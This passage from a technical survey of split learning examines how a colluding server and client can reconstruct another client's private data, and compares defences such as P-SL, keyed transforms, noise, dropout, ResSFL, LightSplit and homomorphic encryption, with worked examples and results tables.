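$$W_c = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Applying the inverse of this matrix to the victim's smashed data gives

$$W_c^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 11 \\ 8 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 11 \\ 8 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 4.67 \\ 1.67 \end{pmatrix}$$

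The colluder's decoder reconstructs the colluder's own data perfectly but reconstructs the victim's data incorrectly. More training samples would not reduce this error, because it comes entirely from the difference between the two models. The colluder's model would have turned $(3, 5)$ into $(11, 13)$.

The two matrices have the same top row, so the decoded pair still satisfies $2a + b = 11$, as the real input does. Models that are partly alike therefore leak part of the data to the attacker.

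### How much the attack still recovers

Pham and colleagues repeated their collusion attack on P-SL with the same setup of six clients, each with two convolutional layers. Under weight sharing, client 1 had reconstructed the others' images with an SSIM of 0.95 or more. Under P-SL, the SSIM was between 0.50 and 0.53 when all clients had equal amounts of data. They also tested an unequal split in which client 1 had 600 images and client 6 had 22,800.

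| Test | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 | Client 5 | Client 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal data, client 1 attacks | 0.97 (own) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Unequal data, client 1 attacks | 0.95 (own) | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Unequal data, client 6 attacks | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.97 (own) |
| Images held in the unequal tests | 600 | 1,800 | 5,400 | 11,400 | 18,000 | 22,800 |

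The attacker with more data did better, averaging 0.58 compared with 0.45, but the attacker's data were not the only factor. With 600 images, client 1 did as well against clients 3 and 4 as it had with 10,000 in the balanced test. Client 6 did best against clients 4 and 5, which also had plenty of data. Models trained on many similar images may end up more alike. If so, a server should collude with a client that has a lot of data, and other clients with a lot of data would be most at risk. Two attackers on one task are not enough to be sure of this.

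In the balanced test, the mean squared error was 0.0004 for client 1's own images and between 0.01 and 0.02 for other clients' images, which is 25 to 50 times as high. The study's text gives the difference as more than 100 times. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical pixel was off by 2% of the full range for client 1's images and by 10–14% for the others'.

P-SL also reduced leakage from heart signals. A small network sorted electrocardiogram recordings into five classes of heart condition, and each of six clients ran only the network's first convolutional layer. The researchers compared real and reconstructed signals by distance correlation, which ranges from 0 for unrelated signals to 1 for the strongest match. The distance correlation was 0.99 for client 1's own recordings and averaged 0.86 for the other clients'. Dynamic time warping, which measures the difference between two curves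 after stretching them to line up, rose from 0.15 to 0.69. The reconstructions of the other clients' recordings were clearly worse, but a distance correlation of 0.86 still indicates a strong relationship with the private signal. Classification accuracy was 97.2%, compared with 98.4% under ordinary split learning.

### Is 0.5 low enough?

Every P-SL score in the table is above 0.3, the threshold He and colleagues used for a recognisable image. The errors in the balanced test correspond to a PSNR of about 17–20 decibels, also above their threshold of 10. Those thresholds came from other pictures and networks, though, and Pham and colleagues describe their reconstructions as vague and noisy. A test with human judges would be more informative than either threshold.

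They attribute the remaining leakage to the colluding client's model, which works as a ready-made substitute for the victim's. In a query-free attack, the server has to train such a substitute itself, whereas under P-SL the colluding client's model has already trained with the same server-side model on data from the same distribution.

If this explanation is right, a colluding client under P-SL has little to offer that a server couldn't produce alone from similar labelled images. P-SL would then work well against collusion but would not protect the victim from a capable server. Leakage should also be lower when clients have different kinds of data, but the study did not measure this.

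The attacker in these tests was fairly weak because it trained an ordinary decoder on one client's model and applied it unchanged to the other clients. Two server-only attacks, SDAR and the FORA attack from *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, adapt to the victim's smashed data and don't need clients to share weights. P-SL would make these attacks more laborious, since the server would need a separate stand-in model for each victim, but it would not block them.

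A colluding client could also give the server a better starting point for such an attack. In the small example, suppose both inputs average 4. The victim's smashed data then average $(12, 8)$, while the colluder's matrix produces an average of $(12, 12)$. The server can infer that the top row may be right but the bottom row is wrong, and adjust the bottom row. Nobody appears to have tested this combination against P-SL.

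#### Common starting weights

P-SL's protection also depends on how clients choose their initial weights. In the basic algorithm, each client initialises its own model, but clients are not required to use different random values. In a parallel version, all clients receive "the same model" during setup. If that means the same weights as well as the same architecture, every client processes its first batch with a model that the colluder knows exactly.

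Later batches would be harder to decode, but perhaps not by much at first, because the clients' models diverge gradually. The victim's model processes every training image during the first pass through the data, so colluders could concentrate on the smashed data from that period. A simple precaution is for each client to generate its own random initial weights and keep them secret.

Clients that fine-tune a pretrained model can't take that precaution, because they all start from the same weights. P-SL would probably give little protection with language models, because their weights change little during fine-tuning.

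#### Access to the victim's own model

P-SL protects smashed data only by keeping attackers from the model they need to train a decoder. The scores of 0.95–0.97 on the attackers' own images show that P-SL does not make the data harder to invert with the right decoder, so the defence fails if an attacker can query the victim's client-side model.

The victim would not normally allow this, but someone else might have access to its device. A hospital employee, for example, could submit known images, and the server would receive the matching smashed data. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that little more than a hundred such images could be enough to train a useful decoder. P-SL therefore protects the victim against other dishonest clients, but not against a dishonest user of its own device.

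### What P-SL costs

The table gives classification accuracy in per cent. Where P-SL's clients differ, it gives the lowest and highest.

| Data | Ordinary split learning | SplitFed | P-SL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, equal amounts | 93.7 | 93.1 | 92.4–92.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, unequal amounts | 93.7 | 93.4 | 88.8–92.9 |
| CIFAR-10, equal amounts | 85.6 | 84.2 | 81.0–81.8 |
| CIFAR-10, unequal amounts | 85.4 | 84.6 | 59.1–84.1 |
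| Fashion-MNIST, different classes | 54.8 | 58.2 | 54.6 |
| CIFAR-10, different classes | 52.8 | 53.8 | 45.5 |

The P-SL figures for CIFAR-10 with equal and unequal amounts of data come from the parallel version, which uses two copies of the server-side model. Pham and colleagues found that this version performed about as well as the basic one.

The P-SL paper's claim that its accuracy is comparable to that of ordinary split learning is fair for clients with plenty of data, but not for the smallest. On CIFAR-10, the client with 600 images reached only 59.1% accuracy, about 26 percentage points below ordinary split learning. Its first layers have to learn from those images alone, whereas weight sharing would have given it layers trained on every client's data.

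Small clients still do better under P-SL than they would alone. The smallest client reached 88.8% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST under P-SL, compared with 78.6% when each client trained a complete network with a separate server-side model. For clients with equal amounts of CIFAR-10 data, sharing the server-side model added about 12 percentage points.

P-SL also saves each client from uploading and downloading a client-side model every round, but this reduces traffic only slightly when the model is small. For example, two convolutional layers with 64 filters each, as in a standard VGG image classifier, have 38,720 weights, while the smashed data for one CIFAR-10 image contain 65,536 numbers if there is no pooling. For a client with 10,000 images, the weights would be less than 0.01% of the traffic. The time saved by running clients in parallel is likely to matter more. With 20 clients, mean accuracy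 on Fashion-MNIST stayed between 91.1% and 91.4% as the researchers increased the number of server copies from 2 to 20.

#### Clients that join late

A client that joins after training has ended needs to be trained without reducing the other clients' accuracy. Pham and colleagues trained four clients, then added two. Retraining all six on Fashion-MNIST with equal data gave accuracies of 92.3–92.6%. Training only the two newcomers reduced the original four clients' accuracy from about 91.5% to 90.6–91.2%. On CIFAR-10, the original clients' accuracy fell by 10–20% because the server-side model had changed to suit the newcomers.

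When the server also trained on its cache of old smashed data, accuracy came close to that of full retraining, and the original clients did no work. The new clients do no extra work either, because the server returns only their own part of the gradient.

#### Clients with different classes

When each client had only five of the ten classes, every method did badly without the cache. The cache largely solved the problem for ordinary split learning and SplitFed, raising their accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 83.2% and 80.0%, but P-SL's accuracy rose only from 45.5% to 47.2%. A cache helps the server's layers retain what they learned about other classes, but under P-SL a client's first layers never train on the classes that client lacks.

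These tests measured accuracy on all ten classes. A clinic that sees only five conditions may not need its model to recognise the other five. But P-SL offers little to clients that do want to learn from one another's classes. It is most accurate when clients have similar data, which is also when a colluding client's model is the best substitute for another client's.

### Different transformations from different keys

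P-SL relies on separate training to make the clients' models differ. Another approach makes them differ deliberately by having each client transform its smashed data using its own secret key. *From Split to Share* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for classifying images after training.

The basic version, PrivDFS, divides the smashed data among several servers. The client runs one convolutional layer, then blurs and mixes the result, adds noise, and rearranges patches. It sends each server one share and combines their answers. With three servers, an attacker holding one share of a CIFAR-10 image reconstructed it with an SSIM of 0.43, compared with 0.95 when one server received everything. On CelebA faces, SSIM fell from 0.84 to 0.13. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 92.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.3% to 90.8% on CelebA. Most of the protection on CIFAR-10 depended on rearranging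 the patches, since SSIM rose to 0.91 without that step.

PrivDFS assumes that an attacking server can query the client's layers but does not collude with the other servers. If all users apply the same transformation, a decoder trained on one user's outputs works on everyone's. A keyed variant, PrivDFS-KD, is meant to prevent this. Each key determines how the system mixes and reorders the channels and rearranges the patches. During training, the system picks a key at random for each batch, so the servers learn to classify images under all the keys.

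Liu and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker with the entire training set. When the attacker's decoder was trained with the victim's key, a reconstruction had an SSIM of 0.77 and a PSNR of 20.3 decibels. When it was trained with a different key, the SSIM was 0.19, the PSNR was 10.6 decibels, and the output looked like noise. The second case is close to a test of collusion, in which the colluding client would supply outputs under its own key. However, these figures are examples, not averages over a test set, and the attacker did not try to adapt the decoder to the victim's smashed data.

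Each additional key made the servers' task harder, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.1% with two keys to 89.2% with four, 85.8% with eight and 85.0% with sixteen. A larger server network recovered at most 1.6 percentage points of the lost accuracy.

A service with thousands of users would therefore have to give many of them the same key. If it assigned each user one of 16 keys at random, a malicious server would need to enrol about 54 fake users, on average, to collect every key. The server could then run each victim's smashed data through all 16 decoders and keep whichever image made sense.

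### One secret for everyone, or one each

The more clients share a secret, the more likely one of them is to reveal it. If each client independently has a 1% chance of colluding, a victim who shares a secret with 63 others has a 47% chance of being exposed by at least one of them. In groups of eight, as in Jin and colleagues' experiments with shared adapters, the chance is about 7%. If every client has its own secret, no other client can reveal it, though others may still hold something similar enough to help the server.

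Lee and Kim (2026), in *Keyed Nonlinear Transform*, measured what happens when a key leaks. In their system, hospitals run the same public image network and disguise its outputs with a keyed transformation, which shuffles the positions and passes each one through two random layers with ReLUs. An attacker with the key took about 15 seconds per image to find outputs that fitted the disguised data. The attacker then matched 99.8% of the recovered outputs to the correct originals. Compressing each position from 512 numbers to 128 lowered the match rate to 28.8%, but also made the diagnoses less accurate.

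Those recovered outputs come from deep in the network, so an attacker would still have to reconstruct the X-rays from them. But if all the hospitals shared one key, any of them could expose the rest in this way. Lee and Kim note that each institution can have its own key if the server retrains its final classifier for each. Retraining takes only modest computation, but a small hospital might have too few labelled images to train a good classifier under its own key.

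Separate keys also achieve little if the server holds them all. Bello, Jabbar and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Medical Image Segmentation Using Latent Transform Networks*, give every client its own encoder and its own key, which consists of an orthogonal matrix $Q$ and an offset $b$. The client sends $z' = Q^\top z + b$. To train on everyone's data, the server undoes this with

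$$z = Q(z' - b)$$

The key therefore hides $z$ from outsiders and other clients, but not from the server. A colluding server could remove the disguise and pass $z$ to another client, which already has a decoder for its own encoder. Only the difference between the two encoders would then protect the victim, as in P-SL. Bello and colleagues consider decoding attacks by other clients, but exclude malicious servers and leaked keys. They rely on a protected environment to keep the server's operator from seeing $z$.

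In *Ensembler* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024), the server runs several networks on the same smashed data and returns all the results. The client secretly chooses which results to use, so a server trying to build a stand-in for the client's layers does not know which networks to train it against. This made the server's reconstructions much worse, but the defence relies on the server being unable to query the client. If several clients had the same first layers, a colluding client could answer the server's queries using its own copy. The server could then train a decoder directly, without learning which results the victim uses.

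*OSNIP* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network to disguise each word's numerical representation in a language model according to the user's key, partly to stop one decoder from working on every user. Training pushes the outputs for different keys apart, but distance alone does not guarantee that a shared decoder will fail. For example, adding 100 to every number would also move the outputs far away, but a decoder could easily learn to subtract it. In tests on two Qwen3 models, where the server knew the language model but not the key, searching for the nearest words recovered essentially nothing.

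A colluding user would know more than that server, because every user receives the same disguising network and only the keys differ. The user could run the network with thousands of made-up keys and train one decoder on all the outputs. If training made the decoder insensitive to differences between keys, it might also work on a victim whose key was not used in training. Cao and colleagues do not report such a test in their main experiments.

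Clients could also use different architectures, which would make it harder for a colluding client to substitute its own model for a victim's. *FedRE* (2025) studies federated learning with such clients and finds that combining representations before sharing them makes inversion harder. It compares kinds of shared data, not a victim's model with a colluding client's. For split learning, nobody appears to have trained a decoder on one client's architecture and tested it on another's smashed data. The P-SL scores remain the most direct measurement of how much a colluder can recover from a client whose model differs from its own, although the clients in P-SL had the same architecture.

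## Defence by making smashed data harder to invert

P-SL fails against an attacker who has the victim's client-side model. Other defences change the smashed data so that even a decoder matched to that model reconstructs the private inputs poorly.

A defence against collusion has to withstand a decoder trained on defended outputs, since a colluding client can supply them. Testing it only against a decoder trained on undefended outputs can make it look stronger than it is. For example, if every client multiplied its smashed data by −1, a decoder trained on the original outputs would produce nonsense, but one trained on the negated outputs would work as well as before.

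How well this defence works depends largely on who knows the protective step, as with shared and separate keys. A colluder can learn to undo a fixed step that all clients share. If the step is random, the colluder can imitate it but can't know which random numbers the victim drew.

### Noise and differential privacy

The simplest random step is to add noise to the smashed data before sending them. In the small example, the victim's input $(3, 5)$ becomes $(11, 8)$. If the victim adds the noise $(2, -1)$, the server receives $(13, 7)$. A colluding client that knows $W$ exactly would decode this as $(6, 1)$.

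Local differential privacy measures how much such a step hides. Let $M$ be the whole random procedure that turns an input into what the client sends. It satisfies the definition with privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for every two inputs $x$ and $x'$ and every set of possible outputs $S$,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(x') \in S]$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that any two inputs produce much the same range of outputs. Suppose an attacker knows that the victim's image is one of $N$ equally likely candidates. After seeing the output, its chance of picking the right one is at most

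$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + N - 1}$$

With two candidates, that limit is 52% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 73% for 1, 95% for 3 and 99% for 5. With a thousand candidates, it is 13% for $\varepsilon = 5$.

The guarantee holds under collusion because it does not depend on keeping the model secret. A colluder can contribute weights, query results and similar images, but none of these contain information about the victim's noise, so the attackers can only process an output that already satisfies the inequality. The guarantee does require each client to draw its own noise and add it before sending anything. If all clients drew noise from a shared seed, the colluder could reproduce the victim's noise and subtract it.

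The guarantee weakens each time the client sends the same image. The simplest way to account for this is to add up the values of $\varepsilon$, so a hundred epochs at $\varepsilon = 1$ give a total of 100. The attackers could exploit the repetition by averaging the noisy copies. If the client-side model had stopped changing, the average of 100 copies would contain a tenth as much noise as one copy. The guarantee also doesn't cover labels that the client sends separately.

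The meaning of $\varepsilon$ also depends on which inputs the guarantee compares. The smashed data for one image might contain 8,192 numbers. If the noise guarantees an $\varepsilon$ of 1 for each number separately, the total for the image could be as high as 8,192, which is no real protection. Two studies may therefore both report $\varepsilon = 1$ for defences that provide very different levels of privacy.

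### What enough noise costs

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking*, tested noise on SplitFed with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Their attack starts with a dummy image and adjusts it until it reproduces the victim's smashed data and gradients. They varied $\varepsilon$ for the smashed data from 5 to 0.1. The noise was strong enough to prevent effective reconstruction only at 0.1, where it lowered accuracy from 51% to 39%.

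Reconstruction at higher values of $\varepsilon$ is consistent with the mathematics. A guarantee of $\varepsilon = 5$ for one release of a whole image would make it hard to single out that image among thousands, so the values in this test were probably calculated for smaller changes to an image, or without counting repeated releases.

He et al. also found that noise reduced accuracy, in tests with an attacker who knew the weights of the client-side model. To keep accuracy on MNIST above 95%, they had to limit Gaussian noise to a standard deviation below 0.8, or Laplace noise to a scale below 0.5. At those levels, the reconstructions still had an SSIM above 0.4. The choice between Gaussian and Laplace noise made little difference. For the same reconstruction quality, adding noise to the original image reduced accuracy more than adding it to the smashed data.

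The 2023 collusion attack on SplitFed also reconstructed private images despite noise meant to provide differential privacy. Enough noise can in principle stop a colluding client, but the amounts that leave a model useful have often been too small to do so.

### Dropout

As an alternative, He and colleagues proposed dropout, in which the client sets each number in the smashed data to zero with probability $r$ and sends the rest unchanged. The client draws a new random mask each time. Neural networks contain a lot of redundant information, so the server can often classify an image correctly from what remains.

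In these tests, dropout worked much better than noise. It brought SSIM below 0.25 on CIFAR-10 while reducing accuracy by less than 0.8 percentage points. On MNIST, it reached the same SSIM with accuracy still above 95%. The client could use less dropout when the network was split at a deeper layer. To hide MNIST digits completely, it had to zero 90% of the values after the first ReLU but only 20% after the second pooling layer.

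The attacker in these tests knew the weights but optimised each reconstruction separately. A random mask disrupts that method because the attacker tries to match zeros that carry no information about the image. A decoder trained on masked outputs can instead learn to fill in the missing values. A colluding client could produce the training pairs of images and masked outputs by generating its own random masks.

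Li and colleagues found that dropout gave little protection against trained decoders on CIFAR-100. Zeroing 15% of the values lowered accuracy from 68.5% to 64.2% but raised the mean squared error of the reconstructions only from 0.005 to 0.006. The two studies used different networks and dropout rates, but the change of attacker probably explains much of the difference in their results.

Dropout also protects less when the client sends the same data repeatedly. If the client sends the same image ten times with $r = 0.6$ and the model doesn't change, the chance that a given value stays hidden every time is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. Unlike noise, dropout reveals exact values whenever it doesn't hide them.

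### Training the client-side model to leak less

Some defences train the client-side model to produce smashed data that reveal less about the input, whereas noise and dropout leave that model unchanged.

NoPeek, a 2020 method whose creators include the inventors of split learning, adds a penalty based on distance correlation:

$$\min_{u,w}\; L(g_w(f_u(x)), y) + \alpha\, DCor(x, f_u(x))$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. To compute the second, the client measures how strongly the distances between images in a batch correlate with the distances between their smashed data. The correlation is high if images that differ greatly also have very different smashed data. The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly training discourages a high correlation.

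Smashed data can have a low correlation with the inputs and still be invertible. If a client encrypted its images with a fixed key, the distances between the encrypted images would reveal almost nothing about the originals, but anyone with the key could recover every pixel. A colluding client can likewise train a decoder to undo whatever mixing the penalty produced.

ResSFL, the method Li and colleagues developed, addresses this by including a decoder in the training. The client trains its own simulated attacker $D$ alongside the network:

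$$\min_{u,w}\; \max_{D}\; \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(g_w(f_u(x)), y) + \lambda\, SSIM(D(f_u(x)), x) \Big]$$

In each training step, the client first keeps its model fixed and updates the decoder to raise the SSIM of its reconstructions. The client and server then update their layers, with the decoder fixed, to classify accurately while lowering that SSIM. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much privacy counts relative to accuracy. Computing the SSIM requires the original images, so the decoder has to stay on the client.

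ResSFL also adds a bottleneck, a pair of layers that compresses 128 channels of smashed data into eight and then expands them again. On the network used in the main tests, the bottleneck represents each image with 512 numbers, compared with 3,072 in the image itself.

Training against a strong decoder takes a lot of computation. The strongest one Li and colleagues used needed over three times as much as the client-side model. Protection also takes time to develop, so smashed data from the first epochs would be easy to invert. To avoid both problems, a participant or third party with ample computing power first trains a model that resists inversion on another dataset. Clients start from that model and adapt it to their own task, training against the weakest decoder and updating that decoder only once every five steps. The client then does about 27% more computation than in ordinary SplitFed.

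### ResSFL against an attacker with the model

Li and colleagues gave the attacker the client-side model's weights, unlimited queries, knowledge of the defence and images from the same dataset. A colluding client could provide the same access, and few defences have been tested so directly against it. The attacker tried four decoders of increasing size and kept the best one.

The table gives their results on CIFAR-100 with two clients and a client-side model of two layers. Without any defence, accuracy was 68.5% and the best decoder's mean squared error was 0.005. A higher error means better privacy.

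| Defence | Accuracy (%) | Error, weakest decoder | Error, best decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise, scale 0.05 | 65.4 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Laplace noise, scale 0.10 | 58.4 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Dropout, $r = 0.25$ | 57.8 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| Distance correlation, $\alpha = 2$ | 62.1 | 0.051 | 0.019 |
| Bottleneck alone, eight channels | 63.4 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| ResSFL | 67.5 | 0.072 | 0.050 |

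ResSFL raised the reconstruction error tenfold, to 0.050, and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. The typical pixel was off by about 22% of the full range, compared with 7% without a defence. The results held up when the number of clients rose to 100, with an error of 0.046 and accuracy of 65.8%.

The distance-correlation row shows how much the choice of attacker matters. The method's error was 0.051 against the weakest decoder, slightly higher than ResSFL's error against the best decoder. Against the best decoder, the distance-correlation method's error fell to 0.019, just short of the 0.02 target that Li and colleagues had set for a resistant model.

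Images reconstructed under ResSFL still had an average SSIM of 0.547, well above He and colleagues' threshold for a recognisable image. This is close to the 0.50–0.53 for P-SL, but the scores do not show which defence is stronger. The studies used different data, and the attacker on ResSFL had the victim's model, while the colluder attacking P-SL had only its own.

The protection depended heavily on the choice of datasets. The main result came from preparing the model on CIFAR-10 and adapting it to CIFAR-100. When the datasets were swapped, the reconstruction error was only 0.005, which gave the clients almost no protection. On FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity faces, the model prepared on CIFAR-10 reached an error of 0.021, but accuracy fell from 82.2% to 65.2%. Hospitals therefore could not assume that a model prepared on ordinary photographs would protect their scans unless they had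 tested it on similar medical images.

#### When the real decoder is stronger than the simulated one

ResSFL's objective maximises only over the kind of decoder that the client simulates. A real attacker can use a larger decoder, train it for longer or use one trained on millions of other images. Li and colleagues found that models they trained against a simple decoder offered little resistance to a complex one.

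Pham and colleagues later attacked ResSFL with a more complex decoder than the one used in training and obtained high-quality reconstructions. They gave no score for the attack, so it's unclear how much protection remained, and they didn't specify whether they used the full preparation step with a strong simulated decoder. Their result shows that resistance to one decoder does not guarantee resistance to another, but it does not overturn the measurements on CIFAR-100.

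The bottleneck may give more lasting protection than training against a simulated attacker, because a better decoder cannot recover details that the client never sent. A decoder can still estimate those details from similar images, and newer generative decoders are particularly good at this. The bottleneck alone raised the error only to 0.013, so most of ResSFL's measured benefit depended on combining it with adversarial training.

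### P-SL compared with noise, DISCO and ResSFL

Pham and colleagues compared P-SL with three of these approaches on Fashion-MNIST: Laplace noise, ResSFL and DISCO. DISCO, a 2021 method, trains a filter to remove the most revealing channels from the smashed data. Pham and colleagues measured privacy as one minus SSIM and varied the amount of noise, the share of channels removed and the strength of ResSFL's penalty.

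P-SL provided about as much privacy as adding noise with $\varepsilon = 1$, but with accuracy similar to adding noise with $\varepsilon = 3$. It also balanced accuracy and privacy better than DISCO. Unlike DISCO and ResSFL, P-SL doesn't require clients to train an extra network, but it has no setting for trading accuracy for more privacy.

This comparison applies to a colluding client that has only its own model. If the attacker could query the victim's device, P-SL would offer almost no protection, while noise would still hide the input. "Privacy like $\varepsilon = 1$" describes only the average quality of a particular decoder's reconstructions. Noise gives a mathematical guarantee that covers every decoder and every image, but P-SL does not.

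Clients could both keep their models separate and add their own noise. The separate models would make the colluder's decoder less accurate, so the clients might need less noise to make reconstructions unrecognisable. Pham and colleagues suggested combining P-SL with other privacy techniques but did not test this.

### LightSplit's shared projection

In LightSplit, published in 2026, the client reduces its smashed data from $d$ numbers to $k$ by multiplying them by a fixed matrix:

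$$\tilde{z} = R^\top z$$

The columns of $R$ are random unit vectors, perpendicular to one another. Every client receives the same $R$, so the projection is not secret and does not change from one input to the next. It protects the data only by discarding the part of $z$ that lies outside the $k$ chosen directions.

Suppose the projection in the small example keeps only the sum of the two numbers in $(11, 8)$, apart from a constant factor. A colluder that knows $W$ can work out that the input $(a, b)$ satisfies $3a + 2b = 19$, which has infinitely many solutions. But if $b$ is always two more than $a$ in the colluder's own records, the only solution that fits is $(3, 5)$. The projection therefore works best when the discarded information is hard to predict from similar data.

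Cihangiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that compression alone gives no formal privacy guarantee. They point to earlier mathematical work showing that a generative model can recover realistic signals from surprisingly few measurements. To hide more, they add a compaction penalty, which trains the client to give all members of a class similar smashed data:

$$\sum_{c} \frac{1}{|S_c|} \sum_{i \in S_c} \lVert \tilde{z}_i - \mu_c \rVert^2$$

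Here $S_c$ is the set of images of class $c$ in a batch, and $\mu_c$ is the average of their projected data. If the penalty worked perfectly, the server could learn only what a typical member of the class looks like. That would protect photographs of cars well, but not faces in a recognition system where each class is one person.

#### The closest test to a colluding client

Most of the attacks on LightSplit, including SDAR and FORA, came from a server acting alone. Cihangiroglu and colleagues also trained a decoder on the victim's own images and smashed data. They treated its result as an upper limit on leakage, since a server in the U-shaped variant never sees the images. A colluding client with the same client-side model could supply very similar pairs of images and smashed data, so this test is the most relevant to collusion.

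| Compression on CIFAR-10 | Compaction penalty | SSIM | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.940 | 28.0 |
| 8 times | None | 0.440 | 17.7 |
| 8 times | Weight 0.1 | 0.300 | 12.0 |
| 32 times | None | 0.314 | 16.3 |
| 32 times | Weight 0.1 | 0.176 | 10.1 |

The random projection removed much more private information than a compressor trained for the classification task, which still gave an SSIM of 0.917 at eightfold compression and 0.827 at 32-fold. The trained compressor probably keeps the most informative parts of the smashed data, which also help a decoder.

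These results suggest that LightSplit would make collusion much less effective, at least against an ordinary decoder. The tests did not include a generative decoder, and the compaction penalty did not help consistently. In one SDAR attack at eightfold compression, a penalty weight of 0.01 lowered SSIM from 0.524 to 0.374, but a weight of 0.1 left it almost unchanged at 0.527.

In separate accuracy tests on CIFAR-10 with shared client-side models, eightfold compression without the penalty lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 83.5%. When clients kept their own models, as in P-SL, a compaction weight of 0.01 reduced accuracy by 33% relative to the undefended system, compared with 7.5% when they shared a model. LightSplit is therefore hard to combine with separate client-side models, although its projection would make the smashed data less useful to a colluder that already had the right client-side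 model.

### Averaging several clients' smashed data

*k*-anonymity is the principle that each record should be indistinguishable from at least $k - 1$ others. KD-UFSL, the method in *Guarding the Middle*, applies it to split learning by averaging the smashed data of several clients. Each client first adds Gaussian noise to its original images. A parameter server then puts clients into groups, usually of three, and the training server receives only each group's average.

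The random noise probably gives only a very weak formal privacy guarantee. KD-UFSL used a standard deviation of 0.1, and the study reports no value of $\varepsilon$. If pixels run from 0 to 1, two CIFAR-10 images can be as far apart as $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. That is over 500 times the standard deviation, so the noise would leave such images easy to tell apart.

The averaging depends on the other members of the group. If two of the three clients collude with the training server, they can give it their own smashed data, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The server can then recover the victim's exactly from the group average $\bar{z}$:

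$$z_v = 3\bar{z} - z_1 - z_2$$

If one client colludes, the victim's smashed data remains mixed with one honest client's. But the colluder still provides a copy of the client-side model for training a decoder, because the clients average their models after every round. The parameter server receives each client's smashed data before averaging it, so mixing gives no protection if the parameter server shares the unaveraged data with the training server.

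In the experiments, the attacker effectively had query access but no help from other members of a group. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, SSIM was 0.949 without a defence, 0.922 with noise alone, 0.752 with averaging alone and 0.547 with both. The final model's accuracy stayed within about 2–2.5% of the undefended system's.

The benefit was less consistent elsewhere. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the defence raised SSIM from 0.111 to 0.161 for a small convolutional network, though both scores were low. The choice of cut layer mattered at least as much as the defence. For the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, keeping one more block of layers on the client reduced SSIM from 0.547 to 0.035 but gave the client more work.

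### Randomly masking the model's weights

Wang and colleagues add randomness to the client-side model itself. Their method, PM-SFL, freezes the model's weights $u$ and instead learns a probability $\theta$ of keeping each one. Before processing a batch, the client draws a mask of ones and zeros from these probabilities and computes

$$z = f_{u \odot m}(x), \qquad m \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(\theta)$$

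The symbol $\odot$ means that we multiply each weight by its entry in the mask, so a zero removes that weight. The client draws a new mask for each batch, not for each image. At the end of a round, it sends the server another random mask instead of its exact probabilities. The server averages the clients' masks to estimate new probabilities and sends these estimates to the clients in the next round.

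The current mask is private, but the server and participating clients know the probabilities used to draw it. A colluding client could draw thousands of masks, run its images through the resulting models and train one decoder on all the outputs. This would resemble training a decoder to cope with noise, and the victim would be protected only if the smashed data varied enough from mask to mask.

How similar the colluder's model is to the victim's would depend on how close the probabilities of keeping each weight get to 0 or 1. Two clients' masks agree on a weight half the time if it has a 50% chance of staying, and about 98% of the time if the chance is 99%. As training settles on which weights to keep, the two models could become nearly the same.

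PM-SFL partly limits this by letting each client keep some probabilities private. These are the ones that change most during local training, especially those that cross 50%, because the client's data probably need different weights there. A colluder would not know these probabilities, so clients with unusual data might be better protected.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the risk in SplitFed with an attack that matches a dummy image to one victim's gradients and smashed data. A decoder trained across many sampled masks would test collusion more directly, because it would learn which features of the smashed data stay the same when the mask changes.

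## Defence by encryption, several servers and limits on access

With noise, compression or masked weights, the server can still read the smashed data, and a colluding client can try to invert it. Cryptography can keep the smashed data unreadable while the server trains its part of the network, but whether this also stops collusion depends on who holds the keys.

### Computing on encrypted smashed data

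Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer that only the holder of the secret key can read. The small example can illustrate this with a simple disguise. The victim's smashed data are $(11, 8)$, and the server-side model adds the two numbers. The victim secretly adds 50 to the first and 20 to the second, and sends $(61, 28)$. The server returns the sum, 89, and the victim subtracts 70 to get the right answer, 19, without revealing it to the server. Real schemes also allow multiplication, and they add fresh randomness to every message so that the client can safely reuse its key.

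*Split Ways* (Khan, Nguyen and Michalas, 2023) uses homomorphic encryption in the U-shaped variant of split learning. The client encrypts its smashed data, the server applies one linear layer to the encrypted data, and the client decrypts the result and computes the loss. In the forward pass, the server handles only encrypted data.

On the way back, the protocol leaked. Let $Z$ be the smashed data for a batch, $G_o$ the gradient at the output of the server's layer and $G_w$ the gradient for that layer's weights. For a linear layer, the three are related by

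$$G_w = G_o Z$$

The client sent both gradients unencrypted. If $G_o$ has an inverse, the server can compute $Z = G_o^{-1} G_w$ without decrypting anything. Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated this on heart recordings sorted into five classes. The server had the client use batches of five, which made $G_o$ a square matrix, and recovered smashed data that looked very similar to the real smashed data.

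In the revised protocol, the client sends only $G_o$, and the server computes $G_w$ in encrypted form. The server's weights are therefore encrypted after each update, so the server adds its own noise to them, asks the client to decrypt them, and removes the noise.

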